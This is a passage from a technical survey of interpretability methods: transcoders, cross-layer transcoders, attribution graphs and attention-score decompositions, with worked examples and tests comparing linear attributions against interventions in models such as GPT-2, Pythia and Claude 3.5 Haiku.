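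A transcoder is easier to analyse than the MLP, even though it is itself a two-layer network with a ReLU in the middle. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* explains that a transcoder's hidden units are sparse and mostly interpretable, so each can serve as a node in a graph. The ReLU is then inside a node, where it only determines whether the feature is active, whereas an MLP's nonlinear functions lie between the features to be connected.

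Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* counts 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features as interpretable.

### Splitting an effect into activation and weight

Suppose transcoders replace all the MLPs. The vector that enters a later transcoder is then

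x = embedding + attention outputs + Σ_i z_i d_i + constants,

where i runs over the features of all earlier transcoders at this position. A feature j in the later transcoder has pre-activation e_j·x + b_j. Substituting the sum for x shows that the direct contribution of feature i is

z_i (d_i·e_j).

The activation z_i depends on the input, but the product d_i·e_j, called the virtual weight, depends only on the trained weights, so one can compute it without running the model on any text. A virtual weight through an ordinary MLP changes with the input.

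The difference matters for generalizing. Patching on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, one can compare the virtual weights of both features directly. De-embedding also doesn't require choosing an x₀. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Eastern European and Turkish surnames, most of them Polish.

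The formula gives the contribution to the pre-activation, so a feature that receives a large positive contribution may still be inactive if other contributions are negative enough. Normalization also divides x by a number that varies with the input. This number is the same for all direct contributions to a feature at a given position, so it changes their size but not their ranking.

Features at other positions contribute through attention. If a head gives position s a share A_ts of the attention from position t, feature i at position s contributes

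A_ts z_i(s) (e_j·W_O W_V d_i)

to feature j at position t. The last factor again comes from the weights alone, but now two factors depend on the input.

### A graph without derivatives of the MLP

Once the attention pattern is fixed, everything between two features is a matrix multiplication. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses this to build a graph in which each node has activation

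a_u = ReLU(Σ_v k_vu a_v),

where k_vu is the constant weight of the edge from v to u. The paper calls the graph strictly linear, because it involves no linear approximation of a nonlinear function. This is true of single edges. An effect that passes through an intermediate feature can still stop at that feature's ReLU.

The paper proves that the attributions of nodes with no inputs, such as embeddings and error terms, add up exactly to the activation of the output node. Individual shares can exceed 100% because others may be negative. In a text with nested square brackets, an opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the activation of an "inside square brackets" feature just after an inner bracket had closed. A closing-bracket feature cancelled much of this contribution.

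The paper also selects important nodes differently. The usual method runs one backward pass and then deletes nodes with low attribution, so an early node's attribution may include effects that run through deleted nodes. *Hierarchical Attribution* stops the gradient at low-attribution nodes during the backward pass, which removes those effects from the attribution of earlier nodes. On 20 prompts that asked GPT-2 Small to complete a sentence with the right name, it recovered more of the output score than the usual method did with graphs of the same size.

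### Adding a dense linear path

Sparsity limits how well a transcoder can imitate an MLP. If k features are active, a small change in x can move the output only along their k decoder directions, so the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most k. An MLP's Jacobian usually has a much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a matrix that acts on the whole input:

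f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

TopK keeps only the k largest activations. Training starts with W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the average MLP output, so the skip transcoder initially outputs that average for every input.

Inserting a plain transcoder with 32 active features into Pythia-160M raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, and a skip transcoder with the same number of active features raised it by 0.73%. The skip transcoder's features scored slightly higher on automated interpretability tests.

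Paulo and colleagues did not trace any circuits, but they think the skip path is unlikely to interfere with circuit tracing. Because the path is linear, the sums remain exact. Each skip path from feature i to feature j contributes z_i (e_j·W_skip d_i). This contribution passes through a dense matrix with no features in it, so an attribution graph could show the size of the contribution but not what the matrix computes. Part of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from a matrix that still has to be explained separately.

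### Features that write to many layers

In many transformers, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer. Because normalization divides by its length, information from early layers fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

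Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with a single feature. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Here ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of the MLP output y^ℓ, and every earlier layer's features help to make it. The loss covers all layers together:

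Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ).

The norm in the penalty covers all of a feature's decoder directions. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for each model averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively. With a CLT, the Copenhagen chain became a set of features in layer 1. On a similar prompt, the average path from input to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

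The shorter path is easier to read but may be wrong, because the original model may go through the intermediate steps. CLTs also have about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take roughly 3,800 hours to train on an H100 GPU. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs, which they tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They note that CLTs give sparser graphs but are harder to train.

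### From one prompt to an attribution graph

Swapping every MLP for its substitute gives the replacement model. Its errors compound, because each layer passes a slightly wrong vector to the next, and its output often differs from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs at every position. They then hold the patterns and divisors constant and add the error term

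ε = MLP(x) − TC(x)

to each substitute's output, also as a constant. All activations and logits now equal the original's on this prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the same distinction between a full and a local replacement model.

The attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. A feature that is active at three positions gives three nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has weight

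A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}, with w_{s→t} = e_t·(J d_s).

J is the Jacobian of the original model from the source's layer and position to the target's, with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the divisors. The gradient then flows only through the residual stream and the value-output matrices of the attention heads, so J is a sum over paths, each of which is a product of matrices. Apart from the constant divisors, the factors are the identity for each step along the stream and A_ij W_O W_V for each step through a head. For a CLT feature, J d_s is summed over all the layers the feature writes to before the target. For an embedding or error term, the vector itself replaces a_s d_s. A single backward pass from the target gives the weights of all its incoming edges.

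The target's pre-activation is the sum of these edges, apart from any bias:

h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}.

(Ameisen and colleagues print the sum without the source activations. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, who apply the method to a model that also accepts images, include them.)

An edge describes only a direct effect. To rank nodes by their influence along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. If N is the matrix of the results, N² covers all two-step paths, N³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

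B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.

The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If there are several outputs, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each output's probability.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes, and researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

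### A worked example

On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that features for Michael Jordan promote the output "basketball" both directly and through features about basketball. A made-up graph with this structure has three nodes and an error term:

- A is a "Michael Jordan" feature on the token "Jordan", with activation 2.
- B is a "basketball" feature on the last token, with a threshold of 1.
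- C is the logit for "basketball".

One head carries information from "Jordan" to the last token, which gives "Jordan" 80% of its attention. The head's value-output matrix maps A's decoder direction to a vector whose dot product is 1.5 with B's encoder direction and 0.375 with the output direction for "basketball". B's decoder direction has a dot product of 0.5 with that output direction.

| Edge | Virtual weight | Source activation | Edge weight |
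|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| A → C | 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B → C | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Error → C | – | – | 0.2 |

B's pre-activation of 2.4 exceeds the threshold, so its activation is also 2.4. The logit is 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.0. A accounts for 1.8 of it, 0.6 directly and 1.2 through B.

For the influence scores, the edges into C become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the edge from A to B becomes 1 because B has no other input. A's influence is 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.9, B's is 0.6 and the error term's is 0.1. Pruning to 95% of the total would keep A and B and drop the error term.

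If we halve A's activation to 1, B falls to 1.2 and the logit to 1.1, as the edges predict. If we lower A to 0.8, B's pre-activation is 0.96, so B switches off. The logit then falls to 0.44, but the edges predict 0.92. So the local replacement model itself is linear only while the same features stay active.

The original model may depart from the prediction even earlier. Suppose the head attends to "Jordan" because A is active, and halving A also halves the attention, to 40%. B's pre-activation is then 0.4 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.6, B switches off, and the logit is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 instead of 1.1.

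### What is exact and what is assumed

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the direct effects as exact, given the attention patterns and normalization divisors. But the influence scores use absolute values, so two paths that cancel each other in the model both count as important.

Exact sums are no evidence that the features are right. If a transcoder's features were never active, its error terms would contain almost all of the MLP output. Every sum would still be exact, but the graph would consist of embeddings and error terms and explain almost nothing. A transcoder with plausible but wrong features would also give exact sums.

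Applying the graph to the original model assumes, among other things, that the features correspond to steps the MLPs take and that the constants would stay the same if something earlier changed. But in the original model, changing an early feature can alter the attention patterns, the divisors and the size of the error terms, and the graph has no edges for these effects.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can help explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. A graph for a question about a familiar person omits the suppressed features unless a researcher adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

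### Do the weights hold on other inputs?

Unlike a graph, which describes one prompt, the virtual weights in the residual stream are the same for all prompts. Interference makes it hard to read a general wiring diagram from them. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have a nonzero virtual weight, even if they never occur together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active at the same time.

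To filter out such connections, they multiply the virtual weight V_ij from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active i is when j is active:

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

where E is the average over many tokens. This made the list for the games feature much easier to interpret. But it also gives high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, because their features often occur together. And it handles inhibition badly: if i always prevents j from activating, the average of a_i a_j is zero, and the connection disappears from the list. The weights are independent of the input, but deciding which of them matter still takes data.

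Restricting the features to a narrow task also helps. Among features active on two-digit addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Why did the head attend there?

The main objection to attribution graphs is that they hold attention patterns constant, which can hide the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier token "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token rather than another. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are "essentially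 useless" in many such cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, respond by explaining the attention scores, the numbers from which a head computes its attention pattern. If x_q is the vector at the position that attends and x_k the vector at a position it may attend to, the score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing both vectors as sums of SAE features gives

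score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(q) f_j(k) (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with biases and errors.

This has the same form as the bilinear layer in the previous section, with one term for each pair of features. It is exact once the normalization divisors are fixed, though some models need an extra adjustment for token positions. The drawback is the number of terms, because 200 active features at each position give 40,000 pairs for a single score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* earlier used the same expansion on GPT-2 Small.

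In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads had high scores for names in general and especially for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this in the model by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the token "Sally", but only where selected heads computed their scores. The model then predicted other aunts' names. They had to change about 3–10% of all heads, partly because other heads began attending to "Sally" to compensate. When they held the other heads' attention patterns constant, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Attention patterns thus respond to interventions, an effect that attribution graphs leave out.

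For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. This explains much of the missing step, but not how those features became active.

The attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the head passes all the scores through a softmax, which turns them into an attention pattern whose weights sum to 1. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 2, the first gets only 50%, although its own score and the explanation of that score haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for every position, but a researcher still has to look by hand for the other positions that matter.

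To connect the scores to an attribution graph, one also needs to know which heads carry each edge. Between distant layers, the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers. If v_s and v_t are the decoder directions of two features, head h contributes

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) A_h(p_s, p_t)

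to the edge between them, where O_h and V_h are its output and value matrices and A_h(p_s, p_t) is the attention from the target's position to the source's.

With SAEs in place of transcoders, edges through the MLPs are gradients again and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried, which put features on the attention outputs or replaced the attention layers, led to larger reconstruction errors. Their graphs explain more of the attention but no longer have the linear edges that were the reason for using transcoders.

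### Replacing attention as well

One could keep those edges by training a sparse substitute for attention too. Attention heads, like neurons, are often poor units because one behaviour may be spread over several of them. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes early attempts to deal with this "attention superposition", and compares its results to informal remarks at a lab meeting. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lorsa, a sparse replacement for an attention layer, and reports that Lorsa finds cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, such as copying repeated text.

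The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders and calls the result Complete Replacement Models. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, Neuronpedia users can generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention and MLP features. Lorsa gives attention its own interpretable units, but it adds a second source of reconstruction error, and the attention patterns still need an explanation.

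Other work leaves attention in place and tries to make it simpler to describe. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a few directions in which queries and keys match, which would avoid a long list of feature pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that each head attends to fewer positions. In ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. These explanations are shorter, but they describe the retrained model, whose mechanisms may differ from the original's.

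An account of an attention head that is correct on one prompt may not hold on others. Anthropic introduced HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads, in its Transformer Circuits Thread, partly because a head's behaviour can look different on a narrow dataset than on a broad range of text.

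## Tests of linear predictions against interventions

The sums in an attribution graph are exact by construction, so they can't show whether the graph describes the original model. Researchers test this by changing an activation in the original model and comparing the result with the linear prediction. How well the two agree depends on where the change starts, how large it is and how many features it involves.

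### Gradients in two small models

In early 2024, researchers tested the gradient method on five SAE features from two small transformers, one with a single layer and one with two. Both models have 1,024 neurons per MLP, and each SAE has 16,384 features. The results were exploratory and came from a two-week project. The researchers didn't choose the features systematically, but they reported every one they started on.

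The researchers first checked whether a feature's gradients at different inputs are similar enough to average. They used a feature in the two-layer model that is active on the apostrophe opening a value in a Python dictionary. They compared its gradients at 48 inputs, spread evenly across the range of the feature's pre-activation, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean similarity was 0.70 among the 24 inputs with the highest pre-activations, 0.31 among the lowest 24, and 0.11 between the two groups.

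If 24 vectors of equal length have a mean pairwise similarity of 0.70, each has a similarity of about 0.84 to their average. One averaged vector can therefore represent this feature reasonably well only on inputs that strongly activate it.

The second test used a feature in the one-layer model that activates on "'t", as in "doesn't". The researchers took the feature's gradient at a strongly activating input and added this vector to the MLP's input in the sentence "The quick brown fox …", with five different last words. They also compared the gradients at these words with the gradient at "doesn't", once with the normalization divisor frozen and once with the full derivative. The scores below leave out the SAE's bias and ReLU.

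| Last word | Score before | Score after | Increase | Similarity, divisor frozen | Similarity, full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

In a linear layer, adding the same vector would raise the score by the same amount in every row. Here the score always rises, but by more than twice as much for "dont" as for "testing". The gradient's sign was correct in every row, but its size was wrong for inputs unlike the one on which it was computed.

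A third test compared virtual weights with the effects of interventions. The researchers expressed the Python dictionary feature in terms of the first layer's SAE features, then added each of those features' decoder directions, one at a time, to the input of the second MLP. On a prompt that strongly activated the dictionary feature, the changes in its score closely followed the virtual weights. On a prompt that didn't activate it, the changes were smaller and the weights predicted them poorly.

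### Causes that the gradient found and missed

One feature seemed to detect an opening parenthesis followed by an apostrophe, which is common in Python code. De-embedding ranked that token first, as expected, but it also gave a high score to an unrelated Hindi character, ह. When the researchers put this character in a prompt, the feature activated, though less strongly. They hadn't noticed this when they read the texts that activate the feature most, which is the usual way to interpret a feature.

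The method was less reliable for a feature that responds to "it is", especially after punctuation. De-embedding through one attention head ranked word fragments such as "stitial" and "undes" highest. These fragments did raise the feature's activation, from 1.39 on "then it is" to 1.52 on "stitial it is" and 1.63 on "undes it is". But a comma in the same place raised it to 1.73, even though no punctuation mark ranked near the top. The full stop ranked 9,097th among about 48,000 tokens. In other cases, a top-ranked token had no effect.

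For the dictionary feature, the researchers could see where the approximation failed. De-embedding predicted that the token "VERY" would raise the feature's score, so they moved the token embedding gradually from the apostrophe to "VERY", passing through embeddings that the model never encounters. They changed only the copy that the second MLP receives. The score rose at first, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and fell.

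Linear attribution failed most clearly on the "'t" feature. On one example, excluding the start-of-text token, it gave attention a total share of only 0.34, which suggested that the feature depended almost entirely on the current token. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with that from a prompt where the feature was inactive, the score changed by 1.12. Although the two numbers measure slightly different things (the share compares the attention output with zero, and the replacement with another prompt's output), anyone relying on the linear result would have dismissed attention too early.

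To compare the two methods more broadly, the researchers removed either the token embedding or the attention output and correlated the effects with the linear shares. For each feature, they used the 200 inputs that activated it most and another 200 spread across its activation range. The correlation was generally better on the most strongly activating inputs. For the dictionary feature, it was decent on those inputs but fell sharply on the wider set.

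The researchers recommended freezing the normalization divisor where possible, but their removal tests favoured this for only two of the five features, and only somewhat, on at least some inputs. Freezing made little difference for the parenthesis feature and gave worse results for the "'t" feature. For the "it is" feature, the shares calculated with a frozen divisor had no relation to the effects of removal. De-embedding, however, favoured freezing for "it is". With the divisor frozen, the top token was "is", but with the full derivative, most of the top tokens made no sense.

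### Fitting the connections

In 2023, other researchers had instead fitted connections across many inputs, using SAEs placed before and after the MLPs of Pythia-70M. They trained a linear map to predict the second SAE's features from the first's, trained a small nonlinear network on the same task, and compared the losses feature by feature. They counted a feature as linear if the linear map's normalized loss was at most 0.001 higher than the network's. The share of linear features was 78% in layer 1, 96% in layer 2, 97% in layer 3, 98% in layer 4 and 99.1% in layer 5.

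They called the threshold "sort of arbitrary", and it is lenient. A feature passes if both models predict it equally badly, and a rarely active feature has a small average loss even if a model always predicts zero. The few features that failed did so by a wide margin. In layer 5, the linear map's average loss was much higher than the nonlinear network's, even though 99.1% of the features passed. Most of the worst failures were features with very high activations, many of which respond to the first tokens of a text or its first punctuation mark or line break.

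The researchers then retrained the linear map with a penalty on its weights, so that each output feature depended on only a few input features. One result in layer 1 was

f_out = 0.26 f_former + 0.23 f_old + 0.10 f_young,

where the three inputs respond to the words "former", "old" and "young". The output feature is active on all three words, and less so on "young", as the weights predict. It works like a logical OR. Another output feature had a weight of 0.68 on a feature for words like "said" and −0.21 on a feature for such words shortly after a quotation. It responds to "said" only where no quotation comes before it.

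These formulas are easy to read, but their fit doesn't test what happens under an intervention. A token can be only one of "former", "old" and "young", so two of the inputs are rarely active together in the data, and a formula with a cap on the total would fit just as well. The researchers described their connections as correlational. In a side experiment, they fitted the same kind of map to an attention layer, using only features at the current position, and it predicted many output features well. Attention can draw on every earlier position, so a good fit doesn't show that the map uses the same causes as the layer.

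### Training for sparse and linear connections

In the two-layer model from 2024, the dictionary feature had no short list of causes: 512 earlier features had virtual weights more than two standard deviations above the mean. Farnik and colleagues addressed this by changing how the SAEs are trained. They train the SAEs before and after an MLP together, as a pair of Jacobian SAEs, on the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|,

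up to constant factors. Here x is the MLP's input, y is its output, J is the Jacobian between their features, and k is the number of activations each SAE keeps. The last term pushes the derivatives towards zero, so that each output feature depends on fewer input features. Training a pair took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M, against 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with k = 32, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs. If λ was not too high, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones, and their features scored about the same on automated interpretability tests. When Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on a copy of the model with random weights, the Jacobians were much less sparse, which suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned.

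To test whether the derivatives hold for larger changes, Farnik and colleagues lowered one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and recorded the change in one output feature. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the size of the change almost exactly matched the derivative. When they varied the input over a wider range, the vast majority of the functions from one input feature to one output feature were linear. Many of the others were flat up to a threshold and linear after it. Linear functions were noticeably more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones.

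This is the best result for gradients in any of these tests, but it covers a narrow case. Most pairs in a sparse Jacobian have derivatives near zero, so many of the matches are probably between two negligible numbers. The test compares sizes and ignores signs. It lowers a feature by less than half its typical activation. It also changes only one feature at a time, so it misses interactions between features. For example, the function x₁x₂ is linear in each input when the other is fixed, but not when both change. Finally, the test covers a single MLP, while a circuit passes through many.

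### Estimating the effect of a patch

Attribution patching applies the gradient to the whole remaining network, and attention adds further sources of error. Suppose a head scores two tokens 8 and 0, so that the first gets 99.97% of the attention. If a patch lowers the first score to −2, that token's share falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003 because the softmax is almost flat at the original scores. Cancellation between paths can also hide a component's effect. If the component raises a logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the reduction by 10% lowers the estimated effect to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues warned about both kinds of false negative.

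Integrated gradients largely avoids these errors but needs many more passes through the model. *RelP* (2025) proposes a correction that needs less computation. It keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that redistributes a network's output backwards using a fixed rule for each type of layer. The paper reports that these coefficients agree more closely with activation patching than the gradient does and keep the same speed advantage.

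One common rule of this type replaces a neuron's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. The table below shows this rule applied to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU used in many language models.

| Change in the neuron's input | True change in output | Gradient | Ratio rule | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| −0.75 → 0 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
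| 1 → −2 | −0.89 | −3.25 | −2.52 | −0.89 |

The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current position on the curve. It is therefore exact when the patch sets the neuron's input to zero, including in the second row, where the gradient misses the effect because GELU is flat at −0.75. When the patch takes the input well past zero, as in the third row, the ratio rule overestimates the effect almost as badly as the gradient does. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the gradient wherever the neuron is active, so the rule, which corrects for curvature but not for thresholds, wouldn't help with the "New York" neuron from earlier.

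### Perturbing the model behind an attribution graph

An attribution graph also predicts the effects of interventions, and Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions at three levels of detail.

They began by intervening on whole groups of features, called supernodes. In most of these experiments, they set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation and checked whether later supernodes and the output changed in the direction the graph implied. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so they changed its contribution across a range of layers and kept the MLP outputs within that range otherwise fixed. This prevents the feature's early contributions from altering the later ones, which would count its effect twice.

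The results mostly agreed with the graphs. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified the path but wasn't enough to predict the answer.

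Ameisen and colleagues call this type of validation very coarse. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the results more likely to agree with the predictions. They also held attention patterns at their original values during the perturbations, so the experiments can't detect errors that come from ignoring changes in attention, the main effect the graphs leave out.

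At the next level, they deleted single features. A feature's influence score, which covers all paths to the output, predicted the effect of deletion significantly better than its direct edges or its activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the relative effect of deleting the earlier feature was 0.72. A rank correlation measures whether larger predicted effects tend to be larger real ones. This result is therefore useful for choosing which connections to investigate, but it doesn't show that the edge weights have the right size.

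The most demanding test compared all the activation changes that the same intervention caused in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer after the intervention, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the error at that layer could come entirely from the direction of the change, with its size about right.

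The errors then accumulated from layer to layer. The predicted directions got gradually worse, and the predicted sizes eventually became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors are the cause, because they can't grow to limit the effect of a change. The local replacement model's predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Yet explanations of a model's output often need paths that span that many layers.

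### Do the effects of several features add up?

Most of these tests change one feature or one group of features. An explanation that lists a share for each feature also implies that the shares can be added. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests this by removing many combinations of features.

For each prompt, they take the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token position. They keep a subset S of them and remove the rest, which changes the activation x to

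x(S) = x − Σ_{i not in S} f_i d_i.

Everything else in x, including the error term, stays the same. The language model then continues its forward pass from x(S), and the researchers record a score g(S), such as the difference between two logits. They sample 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They use 256 to fit a first-order model, which gives each feature one fixed effect, and the other 128 to test it. The first-order residual is the share of the variance in g that the best such model leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly.

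The "New York" neuron shows how to interpret this number. Its score is 0.5 if both words are present and 0 for the other three combinations. The best first-order model is −0.125 + 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂, with a residual of one third, so a first-order model explains two thirds of the variance even for an AND gate. But removing one word from the full phrase lowers the score by 0.5, twice the fitted effect of 0.25 per word. Using these single removals to predict the other combinations gives −0.5 when both words are missing, and a mean squared error of 1.33 times the variance. A low residual therefore shows that some set of fixed effects fits the data, but not that gradients or single deletions would find those effects.

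With this measure, Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and factual recall, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so first-order models typically explained 92–98% of the variance. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of held-out subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random triples gave worse results in every case, so the improvement didn't come merely from making the model more flexible.

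Ma and colleagues tested whether this near-additivity is due to the SAE features or would hold for any way of dividing up the activation. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that have the same total and span the same space. The mixtures had higher median residuals in all 18 comparisons, though in a few the difference was tiny. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.120 for the mixtures and 0.022 for the SAE features. SAE features thus seem to be better units for a linear account than arbitrary directions, even though standard SAE training doesn't optimize for this. However, across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had little relation to how well first-order models predicted the effects of combinations.

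The low residuals come from layers 21 to 24, where relatively little of the model is left to run. At the earliest layers tested in the three models, the residuals for copying, factual recall and a task about identifying the right person in a sentence were between 0.11 and 0.28. They were lower at the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 0.20 to 0.26. Removing only half of each contribution also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the model is close to linear for small changes. Considering more features generally raised the residual.

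The effects of steering, which adds feature directions to change a model's behaviour, were far less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The first-order model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. The first-order residual was 0.22 for engineering and 0.92 for chemistry. For law, adding pairwise terms made the predictions worse. Steering may be less additive partly because each direction acts on a residual stream that earlier ones have changed, and because accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit.

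### What an intervention can miss

All these tests judge the linear prediction against the result of the intervention, but an intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce. SAE features are never negative, so setting one to the negative of its activation gives the later layers inputs outside the range they received in training. Removing a token's whole embedding has a similar effect. If a linear prediction fails in such a state, the explanation may still be right for ordinary inputs. Success is also less informative there, because a strong enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model hardly uses that direction on real text.

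Taking the replacement value from another prompt keeps each component within its normal range, but the combination may still be unnatural, and the result depends on which prompt one chooses. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which measures of a circuit's faithfulness changed considerably with seemingly minor details of the ablation method. A correlation between attribution and ablation therefore applies only to the kind of ablation used to measure it.

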